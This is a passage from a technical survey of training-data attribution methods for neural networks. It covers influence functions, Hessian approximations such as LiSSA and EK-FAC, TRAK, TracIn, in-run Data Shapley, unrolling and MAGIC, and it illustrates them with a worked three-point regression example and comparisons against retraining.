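Adding the members' scores gives an estimate of the effect of deleting a group. In the one-parameter model, this estimate equals the true change multiplied by one minus the sum of the members' leverages. With two copies of the outlier, the fitted slope is 0.4 and each copy has a leverage of 25/55. The summed estimate predicts a slope of 0.545 after both copies are deleted, but the true slope is 2, so the estimate captures 9% of the change.

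Something similar happens with larger models. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a 2019 study in which Koh and colleagues removed coherent subpopulations of the training data and compared the actual effects with the summed estimates. The sums tended to understate the effects but ranked the groups in nearly the right order. Summed scores can therefore help someone decide which of several groups to investigate, but they are poor estimates of the effect of removing one. Another 2020 method adds higher-order terms to the approximation to account for interactions within a group.

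### Avoiding the Hessian

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which takes about four terabytes to store at single precision, and the time needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width. Koh and Liang avoid forming the Hessian. They first compute the vector $s = H^{-1}\nabla L(z;\theta)$ for the explained instance. The influence of each training instance is then $\frac{1}{n}s^\top\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$, so they can compute $s$ once and reuse it for the whole training set.

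That calculation relies on Hessian-vector products. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. Automatic differentiation can compute it with about as much computation as a gradient, without storing $H$. There are two common ways to compute $H^{-1}v$ from these products.

Conjugate gradients is a standard algorithm that treats the inversion as a minimisation problem. The vector $t$ that minimises $\frac{1}{2}t^\top H t - v^\top t$ is $H^{-1}v$, and each step towards it needs one Hessian-vector product. An exact answer can take as many steps as there are parameters, but far fewer steps usually give a good approximation. Each step passes through the entire training set, which is slow when the set is large.

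Stochastic estimation uses a few randomly sampled instances at each step. The usual algorithm, LiSSA, starts from $r_0 = v$ and repeats

$$r_j = v + (I - \alpha \tilde{H})\,r_{j-1}$$

where $\tilde{H}$ is the Hessian on the sample and $\alpha$ is a small constant. After many steps, $\alpha r_j$ approaches $H^{-1}v$. In the three-point example, with $H = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the successive values using the full Hessian are $v$, $1.5v$, $1.75v$ and so on towards $2v$. Multiplying by 0.05 gives $v/10$, as it should.

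Koh and Liang found this much faster than conjugate gradients. On a logistic regression for handwritten digits, it gave accurate results after sampling fewer instances than the training set contained. The method is harder to use on large networks. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, note that accurate results often take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite several hours for a single explained instance. Since every explained instance needs its own vector $s$, retraining can take less computation when explaining a great many predictions.

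### Damping

A trained network is rarely at a true minimum, so its Hessian $H$ often has directions in which the loss is flat or curves downwards. The Hessian has no inverse if any direction is flat, and LiSSA's estimate grows without limit if any curves downwards. The standard remedy, damping, adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal and inverts $H + \lambda I$, where $\lambda$ must be large enough to outweigh the most negative curvature.

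Damping makes the scores computable, but it also changes them. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the multiplier for a direction with curvature 1 falls only from 1 to 0.999, but for a direction with curvature 0.0001 it falls from 10,000 to about 909. Damping can therefore reorder the training instances by shrinking the scores of those that act mainly through flat directions. Hammoudeh and Lowd call $\lambda$ problematic to tune because users may have no correct answer to compare with.

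Many researchers also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix,

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} J_j^\top H_j J_j$$

where $J_j$ describes how the network's outputs for instance $j$ respond to the parameters and $H_j$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. The matrix $G$ leaves out the curvature that arises because the outputs depend on the parameters in a nonlinear way. For common losses such as squared error and cross-entropy, it never curves downwards, so $G + \lambda I$ is always invertible for any positive $\lambda$.

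### EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest earlier application was to image models with 300 million. Their method, EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), replaces the long iteration with an approximation to $G$ that is easy to invert.

EK-FAC first ignores interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own block of the matrix. Consider a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs. On a single input, the gradient for its weights is a product of two vectors, the activations that enter the layer and the gradient that flows back to its outputs. EK-FAC treats the two as statistically independent. The layer's block then factors into an $M \times M$ matrix $A$ for the activations and a $P \times P$ matrix $S$ for the backward gradients:

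$$G_\ell \approx A \otimes S, \qquad (A \otimes S)^{-1} = A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the entire other matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, but the two factors together have two million.

Up to this point the method is plain K-FAC. The eigenvalue correction keeps the directions that the two factors define but re-estimates the curvature along each one from the data. Damping then just adds $\lambda$ to each curvature. Fitting takes a lot of compute, but one fit can be reused for every later explanation of the same model. Grosse and colleagues found that the scores were about as accurate as LiSSA's and that the inversion was orders of magnitude faster.

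Once the inversion was tractable, the bottleneck was computing the gradients of the training sequences. Doing so for the entire training corpus would take as much compute as training the model did, and a naive search would repeat that for each explained output. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation. One was to preselect 10,000 sequences that shared words with the explained output, which risks missing sequences related only in meaning. The other was to compute each training gradient once and compare it with dozens of explained outputs at once. To fit those outputs' gradients in memory, they compressed them heavily, with negligible error. They still searched only a fraction of the corpus, and they counted influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters, and not through the attention layers.

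Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, compare the error bounds of LiSSA and EK-FAC and conclude that EK-FAC's error is much smaller for large models. Their bound assumes that EK-FAC gets the directions of curvature exactly right and misjudges only the amounts, so it omits the errors from ignoring interactions between layers and from assuming independence. LiSSA's error shrinks with more steps, while EK-FAC's is fixed after fitting. ASTRA, which Barez and colleagues describe, combines the two approaches by using EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver.

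The choice of solver affects how widely the method applies. Conjugate gradients and LiSSA need only gradients and Hessian-vector products, so they work with any architecture. EK-FAC needs a factorisation for each type of layer. Researchers derived one first for fully connected layers and later for convolutional and recurrent layers, with extra assumptions each time. Grosse and colleagues had to adapt the factorisation again for language models, which apply the same weights to every word in a sequence.

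### TRAK and random projections

TRAK, which Park and colleagues published alongside the linear datamodeling score, reduces the dimension of the gradients instead of factoring the curvature matrix. It has three main steps.

1. Approximate the network's output $f$ as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values. Each instance's gradient $\nabla f(x_i;\theta)$ then plays the part of its feature vector in an ordinary linear model.
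2. Multiply each gradient by the same random matrix to compress it from $d$ numbers, one per parameter, to a much smaller number $k$. Random projections roughly preserve the inner products between vectors. Write $\phi_i$ for the compressed gradient of training instance $i$ and $\phi$ for that of the explained instance.
3. Apply a formula for leaving one instance out of a linear model:

$$f(x;\theta^{(-i)}) - f(x;\theta) \approx \frac{\ell'_i\,\phi^\top K^{-1}\phi_i}{1 - \ell''_i\,\phi_i^\top K^{-1}\phi_i}, \qquad K = \sum_{j} \ell''_j\,\phi_j\phi_j^\top$$

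Here $\ell'_i$ and $\ell''_i$ are the first and second derivatives of instance $i$'s loss with respect to the model's output. The matrix $K$ has only $k$ rows, so inverting it is easy. TRAK then averages the scores over several trained models to reduce the effect of training noise, and sets small scores to zero.

The denominator, one minus the leverage, is the factor missing from the influence function. In the three-point example, without compression, the numerator for the outlier is 0.733 and the denominator is 1/6. The formula predicts that the output at $x = 3$ would rise by 4.4, from 1.6 to 6, which is exactly right. Park and colleagues nevertheless dropped the denominator in practice because it made little difference to their results.

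*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the error from each step. It compares two extreme cases, one where the explained instance is in the training set and one where it is independent of all the training data. In both cases, the linear approximation in step 1 can introduce an error as large as the influence it is meant to estimate, while the leave-one-out formula in step 3 adds almost none. TRAK therefore doesn't preserve the exact ranking of the training instances by influence, but it can still separate large influences from small ones, because the true influences differ so much in size between the two cases.

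Compression can destroy that separation. It scales scores in proportion to $k/d$ when the explained instance is identical to the training instance, but only in proportion to $\sqrt{k/d}$ when the two are independent, so large scores shrink faster than small ones. In a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of scores for identical pairs by the 95th percentile for independent pairs. A ratio above 1 means that the two groups are clearly separated. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influences, 1.42 when TRAK kept 75% of the dimensions, 0.89 at 25% and 0.42 at 10%.

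These results suggest using TRAK to make a shortlist without relying much on the order within it. They do not establish how small $k$ can safely be for a real network, because the theorems cover models with fewer parameters than training instances, and most image networks have many more. The required $k$ also depends on the size of the model's true parameter vector, which is unknown in practice. In experiments with CIFAR-10 photographs, step 3 likewise did little harm, and severe compression made the ranking worse.

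Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a non-random projection that keeps only the directions in which the Hessian has the most extreme curvature. It speeds up influence functions by three to four orders of magnitude.

### Comparisons with retraining

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the effects of actual deletions. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They also tested a convolutional network that had not converged after 500,000 training steps, which violates the method's assumptions. With damping, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86.

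Koh and Liang also tested a support vector machine, whose loss function has a sharp corner. The second derivative does not reflect how close a point is to the corner, so estimates based on the original loss were too large. They then computed the derivatives from a smoothed version of the loss, without changing the trained model, and the new estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of actual retraining.

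These checks were encouraging but small. The convolutional network had 2,616 parameters and was trained on a tenth of MNIST, about 6,000 images. Unlike most modern networks, it had fewer parameters than training images.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested deeper networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* and found that the estimates often failed to predict the effect of retraining. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, accuracy depended on the network's width and depth, its random initialisation, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and which instance was being explained. Later work by other researchers supported the finding, and the estimates were particularly inaccurate when regularisation was weak.

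Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accept that the mismatch is real but dispute the explanation. They divide it into five parts:

- **Warm-start gap.** Many settings of a network's parameters fit the data about equally well, and retraining from scratch may reach a different one. The influence function describes only the surroundings of the current one.
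- **Proximity gap.** Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.
- **Non-convergence gap.** Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. If training then resumes without one instance, much of the change comes from the additional training and not from the deletion.
- **Linearisation error.** The parameters do not move at a constant rate as the weight falls to zero.
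- **Solver error.** LiSSA and similar methods only approximate the inverse.

Bae and colleagues measured each part on tasks ranging from regression to language modelling. The three gaps dominated, and for most networks the two errors were at least ten times smaller. In a small language model trained for only ten passes through its data, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

In the three-point example, by contrast, the whole discrepancy between 0.778 and 2 is linearisation error. The loss has a single minimum, the fit has converged and there is no damping, so all three gaps are zero. A single example seldom dominates a fit to thousands of images, as it can with only three points. When Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of the training data at once, the linearisation error rose sharply, consistent with the results for groups.

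### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions for neural networks approximate something other than retraining, and they call it the proximal Bregman response function. Let $\theta^s$ be the trained parameters, whether or not training has converged. The response to deleting $z_i$ is the set of parameters that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j\left(f(x_j;\theta'),\, f(x_j;\theta^s)\right) - \frac{1}{n}L(z_i;\theta') + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta' - \theta^s\rVert^2$$

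The middle term pushes the loss on $z_i$ up, which undoes its contribution to training. The last term keeps the parameters close to where they were. The first keeps the network's outputs on the training data close to its old outputs, using the Bregman divergence

$$D_j(y, y^s) = L_j(y) - L_j(y^s) - \nabla L_j(y^s)^\top (y - y^s)$$

where $L_j(y)$ is the loss on instance $j$ if the network outputs $y$. This is the amount by which the loss at the new output exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from the old one. If the loss is half the squared error, it is simply half the squared difference between the two outputs.

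Without the middle term, $\theta^s$ would minimise the expression by construction, so training need not have reached a minimum. Repeating the earlier derivation with this objective gives $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}$ in place of $H^{-1}$, which is the damped formula people were already using.

Bae and colleagues tested the idea by deleting random training examples one at a time and comparing the estimated changes in test loss with three alternatives. The table gives the correlations for networks trained on handwritten digits.

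| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last column is strong evidence that the approximation does what Bae and colleagues describe, though rank correlations were lower for some networks. LeNet's was only 0.52, which suggests that a few large effects account for much of the 0.93. The poor agreement in the other two columns may be partly noise in the retrained networks, because Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 examples per experiment and a single retraining run is a noisy measure of a small effect.

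This result narrows what an influence score can explain. Suppose that a photograph of a bandaged hand gets the highest score for the network's "band-aid" answer to the microphone photograph. The score supports the claim that if someone adjusted the existing network to fit the bandaged hand less well, while keeping its other predictions much as they are, its loss on the "band-aid" answer would rise. It doesn't support telling a user that the network would have been less likely to give that answer if it had been trained without the bandaged hand.

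The narrower claim is enough for some purposes. Bae and colleagues argue, for instance, that finding mislabelled examples does not depend on exact retraining. The narrower claim also concerns the particular network that made the prediction, not an average over retrained ones. But finding out whether deleting the data would prevent the mistake still requires retraining.

A close match with the proximal Bregman response also shows only that the calculation is accurate, not that this response is the right thing to calculate. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they test their scores against it but leave aside how well it captures the events in training they want to understand. They expect influence functions to miss large nonlinear changes, such as the formation of complex circuits inside a network or a wholesale rearrangement of how it represents its inputs. A formula that uses only the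 final parameters cannot show when such changes happened or which instances the network was learning from at the time.

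## Following each instance's effect through training

Influence functions describe a network only at the end of training. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed as an alternative, tracks the loss on the explained instance throughout training. Each time the network trains on an instance, its parameters change slightly, and TracIn attributes the resulting rise or fall in that loss to the training instance.

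### The derivation

Suppose that training uses one instance at a time. Step $t$ uses the instance $z_t$ and moves the parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. The ideal score of $z_i$ adds up the falls in loss over all the steps that used it:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{ideal}}(z_i, z) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z_i} \left[L(z;\theta_t) - L(z;\theta_{t+1})\right]$$

These scores account for the whole change in loss over a run of $T$ steps. Every step belongs to exactly one instance, so summing over the instances means summing over the steps, and the intermediate losses cancel:

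$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{I}_{\text{ideal}}(z_i, z) = L(z;\theta_0) - L(z;\theta_T)$$

The ideal score is impractical because it requires choosing the instance to explain before training and computing its loss at every step. Three changes make the score practical.

1. **First-order approximation.** Gradient descent with step size $\eta_t$ changes the parameters by $-\eta_t \nabla L(z_i;\theta_t)$. If the step is small, the fall in loss is approximately $\eta_t \nabla L(z;\theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z_i;\theta_t)$. This is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so that a step that improves one prediction also improves the other.
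2. **Minibatches.** Real training averages the gradients of $b$ instances at each step. There is no obvious way to divide the actual fall in loss among them, but the first-order estimate is a sum with one term per instance. Each instance gets its own term, divided by $b$.
3. **Checkpoints.** Instead of visiting every step, one computes the gradients at $k$ saved checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$:

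$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{TracIn}}(z_i, z) = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \eta_c\, \nabla L(z;\theta_c) \cdot \nabla L(z_i;\theta_c)$$

Only the ideal scores are guaranteed to sum to the total fall in loss, but the first-order approximation is usually good. Pruthi and colleagues compared the estimated and actual changes in loss at each training step for 100 MNIST test images and found a correlation of 0.978.

The checkpoint formula is a heuristic. It assumes that training uses every instance exactly once between checkpoints, that the step size stays constant over that interval, and that an instance's gradients at the checkpoint resemble those when training used it. The choice of checkpoints therefore matters. On MNIST, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final one did, because gradients become tiny once the loss has flattened. In a test on CIFAR-10, the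 30th checkpoint revealed more mislabelled deer and frogs, while the 150th revealed more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learns some classes earlier than others.

### One pass over the three points

In the example with the model $y = \theta x$, training starts from $\theta = 0$, uses a step size of 0.01, and visits each training point once. The explained instance is again (3, 6).

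| Point used | Slope before the step | Gradient of the point | Gradient of (3, 6) | First-order score | Actual fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0 | −2.00 | −18.00 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| (2, 4) | 0.020 | −7.92 | −17.82 | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| (5, 1.2) | 0.099 | −3.52 | −17.11 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The first-order scores sum to 2.37 and the loss actually falls by 2.34, from 18 to 15.66.

The outlier (5, 1.2) is a proponent here, although leave-one-out retraining gave it an influence of −9.68. This happens because training starts with a slope that is too low for every point. The outlier lies on the line $y = 0.24x$, so until the slope reaches 0.24, learning from the outlier raises the slope, which also reduces the error on (3, 6). At the fitted slope of 0.533, the gradient is +7.33 for the outlier and −13.2 for (3, 6). Their product is negative, so another step on the outlier would make the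 prediction for (3, 6) worse.

If the passes continue, the outlier's total score becomes negative during the fourth pass. It then keeps falling by about 1 per pass, even after the slope has settled into a steady cycle. A TracIn score therefore depends on how long training lasted, including any time after the model stopped improving.

Both methods are right about the outlier, but they measure different things. Tracing divides the model's progress on the explained instance among the training instances, and the outlier contributed to that progress early in training. Deletion compares the finished model with one trained without the outlier. Someone deciding whether to remove the outlier needs the deletion score, and a positive TracIn score would mislead them.

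### The mislabelling test

Early evidence for TracIn came mostly from finding wrong labels. Pruthi and colleagues trained ResNet-56, a 56-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. They then changed the labels of 10% of the training images, each to the wrong class to which the network gave the highest probability, and trained again. They ranked all the images by self-influence. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the changed labels. The top fifth contained less than 50% when the ranking came from influence functions or from representer points, a method based on last-layer embeddings.

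The comparison used only the last layer's gradients, because inverting the Hessian of the whole network would have taken too much compute, so we can't tell from it how well influence functions would do with all the layers. On a smaller MNIST network, the researchers did use all the parameters, and TracIn again found more of the wrong labels than influence functions did. But their procedure for estimating influence functions was noisy and sometimes failed to converge.

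A more basic weakness is that the test gives little evidence of whether TracIn picks the right training images for other predictions. At a single checkpoint, TracIn's self-influence is the dot product of a gradient with itself, which is the gradient's squared length, so finding wrong labels this way shows that mislabelled images have large gradients. Nautiyal (2026), in *Traceprop*, ran a similar test and compared rankings by the probability that a mislabelled instance ranks above a correctly labelled one. Self-influence and gradient length both scored 0.795, because they give the same ranking. A version of self-influence corrected for curvature scored 0.781, and loss alone scored 0.705.

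### Data Shapley within one training run

The original Data Shapley averages over models trained on many subsets of the data. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) instead compute each instance's Shapley value at each training step, based on how the loss on the explained instance would have changed if the step had used only some of the instances in its batch. They then add up each instance's values over the run.

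With the first-order approximation, the result is exactly TracIn's step-by-step formula. The estimated effects of the instances in a batch add up, so each instance contributes the same amount whichever others are present, and that amount is its Shapley value. This justifies the way TracIn divides a minibatch's effect among its instances, and Pruthi and colleagues had not offered this justification.

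A second-order version adds interactions within the batch. In the sign convention used here, and with the batch average absorbed into the step size, the score of $z_i$ for one step is

$$\eta\, \nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z_i) - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla L(z_i)^\top H_z \sum_{j \in B} \nabla L(z_j)$$

where $B$ is the batch and $H_z$ is the Hessian of the loss on the explained instance. If the three points form one batch at $\theta = 0$, the first-order scores are 0.36, 1.44 and 1.08, which sum to 2.88. The interaction terms remove 0.12 and leave 2.76, which is the actual fall in loss. They also reduce the credit that copies of an instance get when they appear in the same batch.

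Computing a separate gradient for every instance would slow training down enormously. Wang and colleagues avoid it with a trick they call the ghost dot-product. Like EK-FAC, it uses the fact that a linear layer's gradient on one instance is a product of the incoming activations $a$ and the output gradient $s$. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore

$$(a_1 \cdot a_2)(s_1 \cdot s_2)$$

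Ordinary training computes all four vectors if the explained instance is added to the batch. On GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the first-order scores added almost no training time, and the relative error in the estimated change per step was generally below 10%. The second-order scores roughly doubled the training time, and their error was generally below 4%.

Wang and colleagues tested the scores by using them to clean data. They trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the Pile, a public text collection, and found that about 16% of the documents had raised the loss on held-out text. A new model trained without those documents needed about 25% fewer iterations to reach the same test loss. Influence functions also helped, but slightly less. The running scores also showed when each kind of text was useful. General web pages lowered the loss on a mathematical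 text in the first few iterations, then briefly raised it, and later had almost no effect.

The main drawback is that the instances to be explained must be available before training starts. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that this rules the method out when people define the evaluation data only after training. Anyone investigating a deployed model's mistake has this problem. Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and approximating the scores later, which again relies on TracIn's heuristic.

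### Effects on later steps

TracIn and in-run Data Shapley count only the immediate effect of each step. But a step also changes the parameters from which all the later steps start, and so changes the gradients at those steps. Suppose that training had skipped $z_i$ at step $s$ and otherwise continued as before. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, start from a formula of 2019 that estimates how much higher the final loss on the explained instance would be:

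$$\eta_s\, \nabla L(z;\theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla L(z_i;\theta_s)$$

Here $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step $t$. Each factor in the product describes how one later step shrinks or stretches the displacement that $z_i$ caused. This approach is called unrolling because it writes out training as a chain of updates.

*HyDRA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar formula but sets the Hessians to zero. Apart from terms for momentum and weight decay, this leaves the sum of a training instance's gradients over the steps that used it, each multiplied by the step size. The score is the dot product of this sum with the explained instance's gradient at the end of training. Unlike step-by-step TracIn, HyDRA needs the explained instance's gradient only at the end, so one can choose that instance after training.

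For the single pass over the three points, the formulas give the following scores.

| Skipped point | TracIn | HyDRA | Unrolling with Hessians | Actual effect of skipping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| (2, 4) | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| (5, 1.2) | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

TracIn overstates the effect of (1, 2) by half. If training had skipped that point, the slope would have been lower afterwards, and the next two steps would have raised it more. All the formulas estimate the outlier's effect well because it came last, so no later step could change its effect.

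When Chen and colleagues tracked 20,000 images through one pass of training a small image network, dropping the Hessians cut the time from about 49 hours to 3 minutes. They prove that the resulting error stays bounded if training converges and several other conditions hold. But the bound is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, so it guarantees little when weight decay is weak.

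They also measured the error on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing photographs. HyDRA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.986 with the scores that included the Hessians, and 1.4% of them had the wrong sign. For influence functions, the figures were 0.820 and 13.0%. This test compared both methods with another estimate, not with retraining, so it shows only that dropping the Hessians changed HyDRA's scores little in this network.

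A more practical test used CIFAR-10 with 80% of the labels scrambled. Chen and colleagues discarded the 80% of images with the lowest scores and retrained. Accuracy rose from 31% to 72% with HyDRA and to 42% with influence functions. They had given both methods the number of wrong labels, which is not normally known.

HyDRA's main limitation is memory, because it stores a vector with one entry per model parameter for every training instance it tracks. For a network with 61,706 parameters and 60,000 training images, these vectors already take up about 15 gigabytes.

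### The wrong optimiser

All the formulas so far assume plain gradient descent, possibly with momentum. Most large networks are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which scale each parameter's update using running averages of its past gradients and their squares, so an instance's gradient affects the size of later updates as well as the direction of the current one. Pruthi and colleagues expected the checkpoint formula to keep its form under other optimisers, and Wang and colleagues used plain gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam.

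Deng and colleagues tested this assumption for unrolling. They derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with the measured effect of skipping an instance at one step. The table gives some of their rank correlations for models trained with AdamW.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
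| Small network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00005 | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the optimiser helped every time, but the correlations remained low at high learning rates. The remaining error comes mainly from treating each update as linear. It grows with the learning rate and accumulates over the training steps after the instance is used. Scores for instances used near the end of training were almost perfect, even at high learning rates.

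Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, make a similar correction to in-run Data Shapley. They computed ordinary Data Shapley values by retraining with plain gradient descent and again with Adam. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06, so the value of an instance depended heavily on the optimiser. Their corrected scores correlated at more than 0.99 with the true contributions at each step, but they report both 0.11 and 0.74 for the uncorrected scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Training ran at about 95% of its normal speed. The 0.99 figure applies to immediate contributions, with Adam's running averages held fixed, and does not measure how well the scores predict the effect of deleting an instance.

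### Recording gradients during training

The usual tools for influence functions and TRAK compute the training gradients in a separate pass after training, and sometimes need another pass to estimate curvature. Nautiyal's Traceprop records both during training, storing a compressed gradient for each instance and small matrices that approximate the curvature as K-FAC does. Explaining a prediction later requires computing only that prediction's gradient, so users don't have to choose in advance which instance to explain.

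Nautiyal measured the extra time while fine-tuning language models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The extra time was 2.6% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. LogIX, an earlier tool that can also record gradients during training, added 10.7% and 27.0% in its best configuration.

The evidence on accuracy comes from much smaller models. On a small transformer trained from scratch, Traceprop had a linear datamodeling score of 0.641, against 0.639 for LogIX. On a 160-million-parameter model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, no method scored above about 0.07, and the retrained models were too noisy for the test to separate the methods. Nautiyal's explanation is that a pretrained model already has most of the features it needs and hardly depends on any one fine-tuning instance. Traceprop thus reduces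 the computation needed for existing scores, but we don't know how accurate they are at the model sizes where that reduction matters.

### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom go back to the full unrolled calculation and remove the approximations from it. Their method, MAGIC, treats the whole training run as one long function from the weights of the training instances to the loss on the explained instance, and differentiates it exactly. It works backwards:

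1. Compute the gradient of the explained instance's loss with respect to the final state of training. The state includes the parameters and, for Adam, the running averages.
2. Go back one step. Load the earlier state and the batch, and compute how much a small change in each instance's weight at that step would have altered the final loss.
3. Convert the gradient with respect to the later state into a gradient with respect to the earlier one.
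4. Repeat until the start of training, and add up each instance's contributions over all the steps.

For the three points, this gives the scores in the column for unrolling with Hessians. The calculation needs the states in reverse order, and storing all of them for a large model would take far too much space. The REPLAY algorithm keeps a few and recomputes the others. For $T$ training steps, it stores about $\log T$ states at a time and performs about $T + T\log T$ training steps.

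MAGIC needs no damping and doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum. It is still a linear approximation, but a very accurate one for small deletions. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets and retrained with the same initial parameters and data order, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96 for an image network on CIFAR-10. The best earlier method they tried scored 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 on fine-tuning data and the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly.

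The method requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights doesn't change the derivative much. Many standard training procedures are not smooth and need adjusting. One simple fix is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the influence of the data used in those steps.

MAGIC also needs a separate backward calculation for each prediction it explains, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For the CIFAR-10 network, each calculation takes 15 minutes on one GPU, so explaining 1,000 predictions would take about 250 hours. TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single prediction, but their total running time barely increases with more predictions.

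Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. Because differentiation is linear, one backward calculation can process a weighted combination of many explained instances as easily as a single instance. They run it for a small number of well-chosen combinations, add a forward calculation for each, and estimate every instance's scores from the results. With the same number of backward calculations, their two algorithms outperform the alternatives on CIFAR-10 and on a language model with 92 million parameters. The scores are no longer exact, and they become less accurate with fewer combinations.

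### Long training runs

MAGIC's best results on language models come from fine-tuning, where the run is short and starts from a trained model. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel et al., 2026) tested it on small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic exercises. The method failed over a full run of 30,518 steps. The gradient it passes backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and 44.7% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the size of the gradient kept the numbers finite but did not make them accurate. The linear datamodeling scores were 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, statistically no better than chance.

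The method worked over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues restarted a 152-million-parameter model from four checkpoints, trained it for 100 more steps each time and applied attribution only to those steps. The linear datamodeling scores were between 0.86 and 0.99. A dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint, which is TracIn with $k = 1$, scored close to zero on the same retraining runs. This is strong evidence against relying on one checkpoint, though TracIn normally uses several.

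Even the accurate scores applied only to one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the ranking of the same blocks of text was almost unrelated to the original, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Patterns across kinds of data were more stable, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts consistently over-represented among both the strongest proponents and opponents.

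Lee and colleagues also removed whole kinds of data and continued training, because those counts don't show whether a kind helped overall. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 held-out problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. The worked examples had the same format as the held-out problems, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to set out an answer.

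## Finding training instances that the model treats as similar

MAGIC needs several training runs' worth of compute to explain one prediction. Comparing embeddings needs only one pass of the explained instance through the trained network, once the embeddings of the training data have been computed and stored. The method then ranks the training instances by how close their embeddings are to that of the explained instance.

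Write $h_i$ for the embedding of training instance $i$ and $h$ for that of the explained instance. There are three common scores:

- **Euclidean distance**, with a minus sign so that closer instances score higher: $-\lVert h - h_i \rVert^2$
- **Dot product**: $h \cdot h_i$
- **Cosine**: $\dfrac{h \cdot h_i}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert h_i \rVert}$

If all the embeddings had the same length, the three scores would give the same ranking. When lengths vary, the dot product tends to give higher scores to instances with long embeddings, which can then rank near the top for many different predictions. All three scores use the training instance's label only indirectly, through embeddings that the network learned from labelled data.

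### What similarity misses

In the example with the model $y = \theta x$, the input itself serves as the embedding, because the model multiplies it directly by its only weight. The instance being explained is (3, 6).

| Training point | Dot product of inputs | Distance | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine | Influence by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
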